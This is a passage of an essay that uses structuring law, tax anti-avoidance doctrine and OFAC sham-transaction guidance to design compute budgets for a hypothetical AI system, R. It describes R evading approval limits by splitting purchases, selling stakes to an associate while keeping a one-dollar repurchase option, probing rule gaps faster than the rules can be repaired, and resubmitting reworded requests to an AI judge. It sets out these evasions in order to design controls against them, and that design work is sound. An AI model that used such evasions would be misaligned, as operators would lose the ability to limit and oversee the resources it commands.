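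To prove structuring, the government must show that a person split transactions, knew that banks report cash transactions above $10,000, and intended to avoid the report, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). The money need not come from crime, and the total need not exceed $10,000 on any one day.

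| Cash deposits | Must the bank report them? | Is it structuring? |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 at once | Yes | No |
| $6,000 and $5,000 at two branches on the same day | Yes, if the bank knows that one customer made both | Only if the customer split the money to avoid a report |
| $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Tuesday | No | Only if the customer split the money to avoid a report |

Investigators call the case in the middle row "imperfect structuring" if the customer meant to avoid a report. The bank still files the report, usually without the customer finding out. The structuring offence punishes the splitting but leaves the transactions separate, unlike the step transaction doctrine, which lets courts treat linked steps as one for tax purposes.

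### What Ratzlaf had to know

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada, and the casino gave him a week to pay. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), he returned with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque, which a bank issues in exchange for the customer's money, without a report. The casino sent him to local banks in a limousine with an employee. The banks also had to report large amounts of cash, so he bought cheques from different banks, each for less than $10,000. According to the dissent, he paid off $76,000 of the debt with eight cheques for $9,500 each.

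Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the banks' duty and had meant to avoid the reports. The parties disputed a different section of the Act, which set the penalty for anyone "willfully violating" the rule. The Court reversed his conviction by five votes to four, holding that prosecutors also had to prove that he knew splitting was illegal.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that people do not always split transactions for sinister reasons. A shopkeeper might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce her risk of a tax audit. Someone else might worry that the bank's reports would attract burglars or reveal his wealth to a former spouse. The law had also tolerated splitting in other settings. An 1862 tax charged two cents on cheques for $20 or more, and the Court accepted in 1873 that a person could legally avoid it by writing two cheques for $10. When Ginsburg wrote, many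 people gave away $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day, because the allowance for untaxed gifts started again each calendar year.

Justice Harry Blackmun replied that ignorance of the law is normally no defence. He argued that anyone guilty of structuring already knows that the government regulates large cash transactions, and so can hardly claim to have had no warning. He also thought the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. Ginsburg answered that juries could infer a defendant's knowledge from his conduct.

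Blackmun's prediction was at least partly right. Investigators had generally not collected evidence of whether suspects knew that splitting was illegal, so prosecutors had to drop many pending cases. People with earlier convictions also filed large numbers of petitions. In September 1994, Congress removed the wilfulness requirement from the offence but still required a purpose to evade reporting. Counsel Stack's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* lists no amendment to the section after 2004.

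### Seizures of lawfully earned money

Requiring proof of purpose should protect people who make small deposits for other reasons. But the government could also take the money through civil forfeiture, a case against the property itself that needs no criminal conviction. Agents of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, needed only probable cause to get a seizure warrant, and they relied mainly on the pattern of deposits to show it.

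The inspector general's 2017 review covered a random sample of 306 of the 431 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized assets in this way, mainly for structuring. The auditors dropped five cases that didn't fit their criteria and could not determine where the money came from in another 23. In 252 of the remaining 278 cases, or 91%, the money came from a legal source. The IRS established tax violations in only 21 of those 252. In the other 231, the owners forfeited $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case. Most of the 252 cases involved businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations.

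These figures don't mean that 91% of the owners were innocent of structuring. In 141 of the 229 investigations with interview records, the owner knew about the reporting requirement and admitted keeping transactions below $10,000. In 54 of the 229, the owner gave a reasonable explanation, such as an insurance policy that restricted large cash transactions, and in 43 of these the auditors found no evidence that agents had considered it. Some transaction patterns also pointed away from structuring. Of 235 investigations with usable seizure documents, 68 included cash transactions above $10,000, which someone trying to avoid reports would be unlikely to make.

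Agents conducted 92% of the interviews after the seizure, so judges usually approved the warrants without hearing the owner's explanation. Only one of the 252 owners pursued her case to a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

The IRS objected, correctly, that the law had never required the money to come from crime. But according to the agency's own manual, the seizure programme was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, and most of these seizures did not. The sample was random and covered more than two-thirds of the cases, so it is good evidence about the seizures of those years, though it cannot show how many money launderers structured their deposits undetected.

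In October 2014 the IRS said it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures mainly for structuring, whatever the source of the money, fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015. Congress made the restriction law in 2019, unanimously according to the Institute for Justice's *Trump Signs Bill to Protect Small-Business Owners from IRS Seizures* (2019). Under the statute as published on FindLaw, the IRS may seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if somebody split it to conceal another crime. The IRS must also try to notify the owners within 30 days. If an owner asks for a hearing, the IRS must return the money unless a court finds probable cause, normally within another 30 days. The reform doesn't change the offence, so prosecutors can still charge someone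 who structures lawful money.

An operator who watched R's purchases for suspicious patterns would face the same risk of error. R might buy 75 hours at a time because its supplier sells them in lots of 75. A run of purchases just below the limit is a good reason to pause the next one and have a person review it, but not to shut R down.

### Raising and lowering the threshold

The $10,000 figure has not changed since the 1970s, and American politicians have pressed the Treasury to raise it. A June 2026 letter from members of Congress put the cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act at $59 billion a year (Orrick, 2026). In July, lawmakers of both parties raised the matter with the head of FinCEN, the Treasury office that collects the reports, but FinCEN's pending proposal to reform banks' compliance programmes did not include a higher threshold (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by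 lawmakers of both parties*). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that his department was working on an increase that would also take account of how long a bank has known its customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*).

Since early 2025, FinCEN has used temporary orders to lower the cash-reporting threshold for money-transfer and currency-exchange businesses near the Mexican border. The threshold was $200 until September 2025, when FinCEN raised it to $1,000, according to PolicyRisk (2025). National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes the latest order, which runs until March 2027 and encourages businesses to report customers who seem to be splitting transactions to stay below $1,000. A lower threshold makes splitting more work but doesn't prevent it. Someone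 who could have sent $9,900 in one transaction without a report now has to split it into at least ten.

The effect of a fixed threshold also changes over time. Inflation makes a dollar limit stricter, because as prices rise, more ordinary transactions exceed $10,000. A limit in accelerator-hours becomes looser, since an hour on next year's chip will probably do more computing than an hour on this year's. R's operator would have to lower the 100-hour limit from time to time to keep its effect constant.

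### A rolling total for R

A test of each purchase and a same-day total both give 75 for R's purchases, so neither detects that R has bought 600 hours. A rolling total covers the day of the purchase and a fixed number of days before it. If xₜ is the number of hours R buys without approval on day t, a seven-day version requires approval whenever

xₜ₋₆ + xₜ₋₅ + … + xₜ > 100

R's total is 75 on the first day and would be 150 on the second, so R would have to ask before making its second purchase. If the operator calculated the total but didn't enforce the limit, the total would be 525 on both the seventh and eighth days.

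R can still buy a lot without asking by splitting its purchases. It can take 100 hours on day 1, wait until they drop out of the total, and then take another 100 on each of days 8, 15, 22 and 29. This gives it 500 unapproved hours in 30 days, the most it can get with any pattern of purchases. In general, with a limit of L hours and a window of w days, R can take at most L × ⌈T/w⌉ hours in T days, where the brackets mean rounding up. The operator therefore knows the maximum rate in advance and can decide whether to accept it. To allow only 200 hours in 30 days, the operator could lengthen the window to 15 days or reduce the limit to 40 hours.

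| Test, with a limit of 100 hours | Highest reading for R's eight purchases | Most R can buy without approval in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Each purchase | 75 | No limit |
| Same-day total | 75 | 3,000 |
| Total for the calendar week | 300 to 525 | 600 |
| Rolling 7-day total | 525 | 500 |
| Rolling 30-day total | 600 | 100 |

The last column ignores R's monthly cap, which would stop it at 1,000 hours if the operator counted them properly.

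Unlike a rolling total, a calendar-week total resets every Monday, so it has the same weakness as the annual gift allowance in *Ratzlaf*. R could buy 100 hours on Sunday and another 100 on Monday without the two being added together. The total for the eight purchases also depends on the day R starts, because the week may end in the middle of the series.

A long window hinders ordinary work. If R needs 20 hours a day, it reaches the limit after five days and has to ask on the sixth. A person who receives requests nearly every day will probably stop reading them carefully. It would be better to let the operator approve a month's plan of 600 hours at once, and to leave approved hours out of the rolling total so that R can still make small purchases.

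The operator also has to decide when a purchase happens. A contract for 75 hours a day over eight days should count as 600 hours on the day R signs it, even if the supplier bills daily. The total should include purchases by linked holders, since otherwise each of them could buy another 500 hours. A program can then calculate the total from only the dates, amounts and buyers in the purchase records.

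### Computing spread over several training runs

A similar problem arises under laws that regulate AI models by the computation used to train them, because a developer can train a model in stages. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with high-impact capabilities. Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities once the "cumulative" computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to the Act's recitals, this total includes computation used for pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning.

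Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁴ operations to pre-train a model, 3 × 10²⁴ to improve its reasoning and 2 × 10²⁴ to fine-tune it. Each stage is below the threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the presumption applies. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and any later development by the provider or on its behalf belongs to the same model, even after release. California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and also counts the operations used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications.

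These totals have no time window, so a developer gains nothing by waiting between runs. That makes sense because a model keeps the benefit of all its past training. R's rolling limit doesn't account for this accumulation. If R bought 100 hours without approval every seven days and spent them all on training the same model, that model would have received 2,600 hours after 180 days, although R never exceeded the limit. An operator who worries about R training other models needs to keep a separate total for each model and never reset it.

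The EU's total also applies per model, not per developer. Two separate models, each trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, both stay below the threshold even if one company runs them side by side. This suits a law about what a single model can do, but it would not limit how much computing one company controls.

Under the Commission's guidelines, another company that modifies the model counts as the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the original took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is 4 × 10²⁴. Two modifications of 3 × 10²⁴ each would be below the threshold separately but well above it together, so testing each one alone would encourage companies to split large modifications into smaller ones.

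A developer's purpose doesn't affect any of these totals. A company that stops training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations escapes the EU's presumption whether it stops there deliberately or by chance. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent.

### Whether an AI system's purpose matters

R's operator doesn't need to prove purpose to enforce the approval limit. The structuring offence, which depends on purpose, covers transactions split across days, which a bank's same-day total misses. An operator with only a few systems to watch can add up purchases over a longer period instead. Purpose still matters when the operator decides what to do next. A rolling total is enough if R bought small lots because the supplier sells them that way. But if R was avoiding approval, it may look for ways around other limits too, which gives the operator a reason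 to restrict it more widely.

"Purpose" can have a practical meaning here without any claim about R's mind. R splits its purchases to avoid approval if it would have bought differently without the limit. The operator can test this, as a court could not with a shopkeeper, by giving a copy of R the same task in a simulated market with the limit at 100 hours, then at 200, and then with no limit. If R buys 75 hours at a time in every version, the limit is probably not the reason for the splitting. If R buys 150 hours at a time under the higher limit and places a single order of 600 when there is no limit, the limit probably is the reason.

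The cash cases also suggest checking whether R had any information about the limit, since a system can hardly be avoiding a limit it has never encountered. Cancelled orders are more revealing. The Ratzlafs tried to buy two cheques at some banks and gave up when they heard that the bank would have to file a report. In 93 of the 235 investigations with usable documents, the IRS relied partly on interviews with bank employees, who might remember a customer taking back some of his cash. R would be doing the equivalent if it ordered 600 hours, withdrew the order when the system asked for approval, and then ordered 75.

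R's written reasoning may also help. If R noted that orders below 100 hours go through without review, that would be strong evidence. The lack of such a note would prove little, because a model's written text does not fully record what caused its behaviour.

The operator can avoid the dispute in *Ratzlaf* by stating in R's instructions that it must not split purchases to avoid approval, which would leave little doubt that R had received the rule. The Supreme Court mentioned a similar case in which a court accepted notices the government had posted about a reporting requirement as evidence that the defendant had broken it wilfully.

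The simulated market can still give the wrong answer if R learned to split its orders during training. Suppose that orders above 100 hours took a day longer in training because a person had to approve them, and that R earned more reward for finishing quickly. R could have learned to buy in small lots everywhere, including where no limit applies. It would then buy 75 hours at a time in every version of the test, and the operator would wrongly conclude that the limit had nothing to do with the small orders. Finding the real cause would require training a second version of R without the delay and comparing the two, which could cost far more than the hours at stake, whereas the rolling total would reach 525 hours whatever the cause.

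## Looking past legal form to substance

System R's total is 2,150 accelerator-hours, and 600 of them count only because R owns half of Company A. Suppose R sells that half to an associate, an AI agent that often works with it, and keeps an option to buy the shares back for one dollar. If the budget depends only on who owns the shares, A's 200 hours and B's 400 no longer count and the total falls to 1,550, even though R can take the shares back whenever it likes.

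A drafter who expects this trick can write a clause about options. For tricks that nobody expected, tax and sanctions law apply substance over form, the principle that the law treats an arrangement according to its real effects, whatever its documents call it. This principle is a standard, so someone has to use judgement to apply it. Even the highly detailed US tax code includes it. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* explains that detailed rules let taxpayers predict what they will owe, but that courts have still developed doctrines that can deny a benefit to someone who met every literal requirement.

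### Gregory v. Helvering

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had sold them and passed on the proceeds, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Freeman Law's *Gregory v. Helvering* describes how she instead used the tax code's corporate reorganisation provisions. These let a company move assets into a new company and give its shareholders the new company's shares, on which they paid no tax at that point.

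1. On 18 September 1928 United Mortgage formed a new company, Averill.
2. Three days later it transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all of its own shares to Gregory.
3. Within a few days Averill dissolved and gave her the Monitor shares.
4. She sold them immediately and reported only a capital gain, which the law taxed more lightly than a dividend.

Averill did no other business. Every step fitted the statutory definition of a reorganisation, so the Board of Tax Appeals decided for Gregory. The Second Circuit reversed the decision in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934). The judges agreed with the Board that a more detailed statute leaves less room for interpretation. But they reasoned that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, so a transaction might match the dictionary definition of every term and still be something Congress never meant to cover.

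The case then went to the U.S. Supreme Court, which accepted in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits, but still upheld Gregory's tax bill. Justice George Sutherland set aside Gregory's wish to save tax and looked at what had actually happened. The Court found "a mere device which put on the form of a corporate reorganization", with no business purpose.

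A program could collect most of the facts Sutherland relied on. For example, it could flag any company that lasted less than a month and did nothing except receive an asset and pass it on. Reaching his conclusion would be harder, because it depends on knowing what reorganisations are for.

### Joining the steps

Courts developed the step transaction doctrine from *Gregory*. They use three tests to decide whether to treat linked steps as a single transaction, and they differ on which test they prefer.

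| Test | Courts join the steps if | R's sale and later repurchase |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | At the first step, the parties had already bound themselves to take the later one | Probably not met, because the associate must sell if R asks, but R need not ask |
| End result | The parties planned all the steps from the start in order to reach one result | Met if R meant to recover the shares after the operator's monthly check |
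| Mutual interdependence | The earlier step would have been pointless without the later one | Met if R accepted so little for the shares that the sale makes no sense without the option |

The first test is the easiest for a program to apply, because it only has to read the contracts, but it is also the easiest to avoid, because R can leave the last step optional. The second depends on a plan that R may never have written down. The price provides some evidence on the third. If the stake is worth $5,000 and R sells it for $10, R has either made a very bad deal or expects to get the shares back.

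All three tests work by combining at least two steps. If R never uses its option, there is no repurchase to combine with the sale, even though R could have bought back the 600 hours on any day of the month. A budget therefore needs a test that also works on the sale alone.

### Two conditions for economic substance

The economic substance doctrine provides one. Courts had applied it for decades when Congress wrote it into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meets both of these conditions:

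- it changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effect on federal income tax;
- the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, again apart from that tax.

A "transaction" can be a series of steps. As Federal Tax Procedure Blog's *More on the Economic Substance Doctrine (ESD) and Relevancy in § 7701(o)* (2026) explains, a taxpayer who relies on possible profit to satisfy the conditions must show that the profit is substantial compared with the expected tax saving. Congress wanted to stop people from defending a tax shelter by pointing to a remote chance of making money.

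A taxpayer whose transaction fails the economic substance test pays the tax plus a penalty of 20% of the underpayment, or 40% if the transaction was not adequately disclosed. On $1 million of unpaid tax, adequate disclosure reduces the penalty from $400,000 to $200,000. Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) says that no defence is available against either penalty, not even a reasonable mistake.

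The first condition suits a resource budget well. R could call on 600 hours through A before the sale and can call on the same 600 for a dollar after it, so nothing meaningful has changed apart from the count.

The second condition would do harm if R sold its half of A to a stranger at full price, kept no rights, and did so only to get under its cap. The sale would fail the condition because it has no purpose apart from the budget, so the operator would go on counting hours that R has really given up. It makes sense in tax law to distrust a transaction whose only purpose is to save tax, but an operator wants R to give up resources when it reaches the limit. The operator should therefore copy only the first condition.

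### Patel and Liberty Global

Section 7701(o) does not define when the economic substance doctrine is "relevant". Congress told courts to decide this as if the subsection had never been enacted, but courts had not discussed relevance as a separate question before 2010.

The US Tax Court first ruled on the point in *Patel v. Commissioner* on 12 November 2025. According to the accounting firm RSM, a business owner set up two "captive" insurance companies to insure his own businesses. The businesses were to deduct the premiums from their taxable profits, while the insurers would owe tax only on their investment income. The court found no economic substance and imposed the 40% penalty. It also held that relevance is a separate question, which a court must answer before applying the two conditions. EY (2026) notes that all the Tax Court's judges agreed. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), the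 court compared the case with older insurance cases and found the doctrine relevant, but gave no comprehensive test for relevance.

The extra question of whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant has so far made little difference to owners of captive insurers. Federal Tax Procedure Blog's *The Economic Substance Doctrine ("ESD")* (2026) reports that Judge Albert Lauber considered it in *Royalty Management* and still imposed the increased penalty. In *Kadau* (May 2026), the taxpayers conceded that the doctrine was relevant because they had formed a small captive insurer, and they lost.

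In the Tenth Circuit case *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), an American telecommunications company planned to sell its majority stake in a Belgian group to its own British parent, at a gain of $2.4 billion. A 2017 tax reform had left a mismatch between two ownership tests. The Belgian company could count as American-controlled for the year because an attribution rule treated an American owner as holding its shares. But the United States taxed certain of its earnings only if an American shareholder actually held shares on the last day of the year.

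Liberty Global carried out its plan, which it called Project Soy, in four days. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings for the Belgian company through dealings inside the group. In the fourth, on 28 December 2018, Liberty sold the stake, three days before those earnings would have become taxable. The law let Liberty treat its gain as a dividend up to the amount of the earnings, and a new deduction then removed that dividend from its taxable income. Liberty later sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

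The company admitted that the first three steps did not meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial purpose besides tax. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant to someone who had followed the code's mechanical rules, or to basic business choices such as how to organise a company. On 21 April 2026 the court rejected this argument two to one. Judge Michael Murphy wrote that the doctrine is relevant when taxpayers use the code mechanically to obtain a benefit that Congress did not intend. He examined Project Soy as a whole, because otherwise advisers could protect any scheme by adding a few ordinary steps.

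Judge Allison Eid dissented, arguing that the doctrine helps courts interpret particular words. If a provision gives a deduction for a "loss", a court may ask whether the taxpayer really lost anything, just as the Court in *Gregory* asked whether a "reorganization" had really taken place. Other provisions are deliberately formal. For example, businesses may choose how the tax authority classifies them, and Congress doesn't expect them to have a commercial reason for the choice. She thought the majority had given the government "a blank check" to attack transactions it disliked. In August the Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case, and three judges, including Eid, dissented.

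Davis Polk, a law firm, complains that the ruling gives no meaningful guidance and is in tension with *Patel*. Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* (2026) reports that three business groups supported a rehearing. One argued that it is unfair to impose a penalty without any defence when taxpayers cannot tell in advance what the standard covers. Hani and Tebbs write that the tax authority has relaxed its restrictions on when examiners can invoke the codified doctrine. Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026) quotes a taxpayer advocate who expects the authority to use the doctrine more aggressively after the ruling.

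The majority's result is hard to fault on these facts, since Liberty did not claim that Congress had wanted it to have the deduction. Eid's approach may still be more useful to someone drafting a budget, who can list the terms to which a substance test applies, such as "command" and "sell", and apply the rest by their form alone. R would then know that the operator will examine what a sale really changes, but that a purchase of 99 hours is below the 100-hour limit, subject only to the rolling total.

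### General anti-avoidance rules in Britain and Canada

Other countries have put a similar standard into a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), and they differ in who gets the benefit of the doubt.

The United Kingdom enacted its GAAR in the Finance Act 2013. It applies to arrangements that have a tax advantage as a main purpose, but only if they are "abusive". An arrangement is abusive if entering into it cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action, given the tax provisions involved and all the circumstances. Under this "double reasonableness" test, a judge who finds a scheme unreasonable must still ask whether a reasonable person could think otherwise, and if so the taxpayer wins. The tax authority has to prove abuse, and it must normally consult an independent advisory panel first. Courts must take the panel's opinion into account but need not follow it.

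Canada's GAAR has no double reasonableness test. A Canadian court asks only whether the transaction defeats the purpose of the provisions used, as in *Deans Knight*. Parliament strengthened the rule in 2024:

- The GAAR can now apply if a tax benefit was one of the main purposes of a transaction. Previously, a transaction escaped if its primary purpose was something else.
- A significant lack of economic substance now tends to indicate abuse, although it doesn't settle the matter. One sign is that the taxpayer's chance of profit and risk of loss have hardly changed, for instance because a friendly party took part.
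- A taxpayer who loses may owe a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit, but can avoid it by disclosing the transaction.

R's sale with a one-dollar option would probably fail both the Canadian and British tests. It leaves R's position almost unchanged, which Canadian law treats as a sign that a transaction lacks substance, and it is hard to imagine a reasonable person defending it, which matters under the British test. The two tests would differ on a less clear-cut sale. If R sold its stake to a regular customer at a slight discount, with no option, a British court might well find that reasonable people could disagree about the sale.

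Britain gives taxpayers the benefit of the doubt because the state is taking their money. An operator has less reason to give R that benefit and could reverse the test, so that a sale lowers R's total only if nobody could reasonably think R still controls the hours.

The amount of avoidance that a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) prevents is difficult to measure. Bens and Monahan could study the 2003 accounting rule by tracking how much bank conduits borrowed. There is no comparable data for a GAAR, because when it works, an adviser drops a scheme before anyone files anything. Court victories involve only the schemes that taxpayers went ahead with, so they don't show how many were dropped. If avoidance falls after a country adopts a GAAR, new tax rates or better audits could also be the cause.

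### Sham sales of sanctioned property

The US sanctions office, OFAC, freezes companies that are at least 50% owned by sanctioned people, so an owner can gain by appearing to sell. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (31 March 2026) uses the term "sham transaction" for a transfer or arrangement that conceals a sanctioned person's continuing interest in property without ending it. The property remains frozen because OFAC looks past legal formalities to practical and economic realities.

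Its examples are mostly simple. One sanctioned oligarch gave his private jet to a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. Another blocked person put millions of dollars into trusts for his young children, then tried to move the money through American banks. A drug trafficker funded an account in his wife's name and benefited from it while she managed it. A company sanctioned for drug trafficking resumed the same business under a new name, with new nominal owners.

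Heritage Trust had a more elaborate structure. When OFAC sanctioned the Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov in April 2018, money from two foreign entities he controlled had already entered the American financial system and gone into the trust, which was based in Delaware. Layers of American and foreign shell companies held formal title to the assets, and representatives acted for him. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the trust and blocked it in June 2022. *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* (Alpert and Zhang, 2026) puts the trust's assets at more than $1 billion.

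OFAC reached a similar conclusion about another oligarch, Vladimir Potanin. He had transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, one for each of his young children. OFAC stopped the foundations' money from passing through American banks, and later sanctioned the company and the foundations too.

The advisory lists seven warning signs. The last column below applies them to R.

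| Warning sign | What OFAC looks for | In R's sale of A |
|---|---|---|
| Commercially unreasonable terms | A price or conditions that strangers would not agree | R accepts far less than the stake is worth |
| Transfer to family or close associates | A new owner who may be acting for the old one | The buyer often works with R |
| Unclear purpose | No business reason, or a buyer without relevant experience | The buyer has no use for computing of its own |
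| Unduly complex structure | Needless layers, especially in places with weak supervision | R sells through several new companies |
| Continued involvement | The old owner still uses or manages the property | R's jobs still run on A's machines |
| Suspicious timing | A transfer just before or after sanctions | R sells just before the operator's check |
| Evasive answers | Vague replies about the old owner's role | Nobody will say who schedules A's machines |

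OFAC adds that "no factor—alone or in combination with others—is determinative". The advisory has no legal force, but the cases behind it were expensive for people who had relied on the 50% line. Alpert and Zhang describe three from 2025. GVA Capital, a venture capital firm, received a penalty of about $216 million for managing Kerimov's investment through his nephew and for failing to comply with a subpoena. IPI Partners, a private equity firm, settled for about $11.5 million, and a lawyer who had been a trust's fiduciary settled for about $1.1 million. All three had obtained legal advice that the property did not appear to be blocked. Alpert and Zhang conclude that checking against the 50% line is now only the minimum a company has to do.

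Davis Polk objects that OFAC has eroded a rule whose main virtue was clarity. OFAC used to say that the rule concerned ownership, not control, but the advisory might allow it to treat any continuing influence as an interest in property. The firm also notes that the warning signs have innocent explanations. Wealthy people set up trusts for their children for many reasons, and an owner who honestly sells their stake because of sanctions is likely to do so close to the date they begin. WilmerHale's *50 Percent is Not Enough* suggests that OFAC might reconcile the two positions by arguing that a person can have an interest in property without holding any shares in it.

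These firms advise the companies that have to comply. The 2025 cases were also less harsh than the size of the penalties suggests, because OFAC found that senior people at both investment firms knew whose money they were handling. Davis Polk slightly overstates the problem when it says that OFAC offers no help in clearing a suspicious transaction, since the advisory treats a competitive sale at market value between unrelated parties as a sign that the transaction is genuine. But the complaint seems fair for a bank that has never met the former owner and has much less evidence to judge by.

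The signs work better as reasons to send a sale to a reviewer than as a score. If an operator treated any sale with three or more signs as a sham, that would create another bright line, and R could stop at two.

### Why rare transactions become common

The usual economic account of this choice comes from the law professor Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). In his analysis, a rule costs more to write than a standard but less to use, because the two differ in when somebody works out what the law requires. The drafters of a rule do most of that work before people act, whereas a judge applying a standard does it afterwards, so people who want to know in advance what the law requires must predict the judge's decision or pay a lawyer to predict it.

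In a simplified version, let F be the extra cost of drafting a rule, r the cost of applying it to one case, and s the cost of applying a standard to one case. For n cases the rule is cheaper when

n(s − r) > F

Suppose drafting an option clause takes 60 hours of staff time, and a program can then apply it with almost no further effort. If a reviewer would otherwise need two hours for each sale, the clause saves time after 30 sales. By this reasoning, drafters should write rules for common transactions and leave rare ones to a standard.

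David Weisbach, another law professor, argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that taxpayers disrupt this calculation. Drafters can get common transactions right and ignore rare ones only while the rare ones stay rare. If a simple rule taxes a rare transaction too lightly, advisers find it and sell it to their clients. The drafters then add detail, the detail creates new boundaries, and the code grows. A background standard lets the rules stay simple, because a transaction that a court will disregard isn't worth doing.

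Almost no ordinary business has a reason to sell shares with a one-dollar option, for example, so a drafter who counted past cases would leave it out. But R might do it every month once the budget makes it valuable.

### A system that searches faster than rules change

Project Soy illustrates how quickly people can find and exploit a gap in the rules, and how long regulators and courts can take to respond. Liberty Global began exploring the mismatch in June 2018, worked through sixteen versions of its plan and carried out the last one that December. The Treasury issued a regulation to close the gap in 2019, but a district court invalidated it in 2022 because the Treasury had not first asked for public comments. In 2026 the Tenth Circuit blocked the plan by applying the standard, without relying on the regulation.

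If a program applies R's budget, and R can run a copy of that program, R can test thousands of arrangements in the time a tax department needs for one meeting. If the operator repairs the rules on the first day of each month and R finds a new gap one day later, R has a usable gap for 29 days out of 30, however quickly the operator writes each repair. Monthly repairs help only if R eventually runs out of gaps. Daily repairs would be better, but hurried amendments can create new gaps.

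A standard covers a new avoidance method as soon as it appears, but the reviews it requires can overload whoever applies it. If each review took two hours, a thousand proposed sales a month would require 2,000 hours of review.

The operator can remove much of this advantage by adding hours to R's total automatically when R acquires them and subtracting them only after a reviewer approves the sale. Flooding the reviewer then gains R nothing, because hours awaiting approval still count. Reviewers also see only the transactions that would lower the total. The drawback is that even after an honest sale of A to a stranger, R may be unable to buy computing for a week while it waits for approval.

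### The one-dollar option

Section 318 counts an option to buy shares as ownership, and a written clause modelled on it covers the original version of R's sale. A program finds the option in R's contracts and adds A's and B's 600 hours back, which brings the total to 2,150 again. The program doesn't need to assess the price, R's purpose or the relationship between the parties.

The clause will sometimes be too strict. It counts even an option to buy the shares back at full market value, which gives R little advantage over other buyers. The operator could exempt options priced above, say, half the market value, but R would then set the price at 51%. R rarely needs such options, so the simpler clause is probably worth the occasional unfair result.

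R can also get the same benefit without an option:

- R lends the associate the money for the shares and takes the shares as security. The associate cannot repay, so R can seize them.
- The associate makes no promise, but has sold the shares back to R after each of the last five monthly checks.
- R never gets the shares back, and the associate runs whatever jobs R suggests on A's machines.

The operator can deal with the first case by adding a clause about loans secured on shares. In the second, a program can detect the pattern after several months, but not after the first sale. In the third, a program that reads access permissions will find nothing if R has none, so somebody has to decide whether the associate is following orders or merely agrees with the suggestions.

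One precise question the reviewer could ask in these cases is whether R can still get A's hours on terms that a stranger could not. If R rents 50 hours from A at the price everyone pays, only those 50 count toward R's total. But if A would turn away other customers to make room for R, R has kept part of what it claims to have sold.

### Who could be the judge

The British advisory panel is a plausible model for a human judge. Its members are independent of the tax authority and give an opinion before it acts. An operator could appoint a few people who know the computing market and have no stake in R's work. They would be slow and might disagree, but publishing their reasons internally would guide later reviewers.

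A language model acting as judge could read every proposed sale within minutes, which would help with a long queue. It should not be a copy of R, because a copy might share R's goal or make the same mistakes. R might also be able to query the judge, or a similar model, and reword its description of the sale until the model accepts it. Lawyers rework their arguments too, but a court does not let them argue the same case repeatedly.

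Even without practice, repeated attempts are a problem. If a judge wrongly approves a sham with probability q, independently each time, the chance of at least one wrong approval in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 1%, R has about a 3% chance of success in three attempts and 63% in a hundred. Real attempts would not be independent, and R would learn from each refusal, so its chance of success could be higher. The operator should limit resubmissions and treat small variations on a refused sale as the same request. The model should be able to refuse sales or pass them on to people, but only people should approve them.

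With a judge in the system, no verifier can prove that R commands at most 1,000 hours, because that would require a proof that the judge is right. It can still prove that the program keeps every recorded holding in the total until someone approves its removal. It can also prove a weaker limit on the hours themselves. Let C be the cap on R's counted hours, and let E be the most that approved sales may keep out of the count at any one time. Then R commands at most

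C + E

hours, even if the judge is wrong every time. With E at 300, R could have 1,300 hours at most. The sale of A would remove 600, so the program would refuse it even with a reviewer's approval, and the operator would have to raise E and accept a weaker guarantee. This limit holds only for hours that appear in the records the program reads.

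## Establishing who owns and controls what

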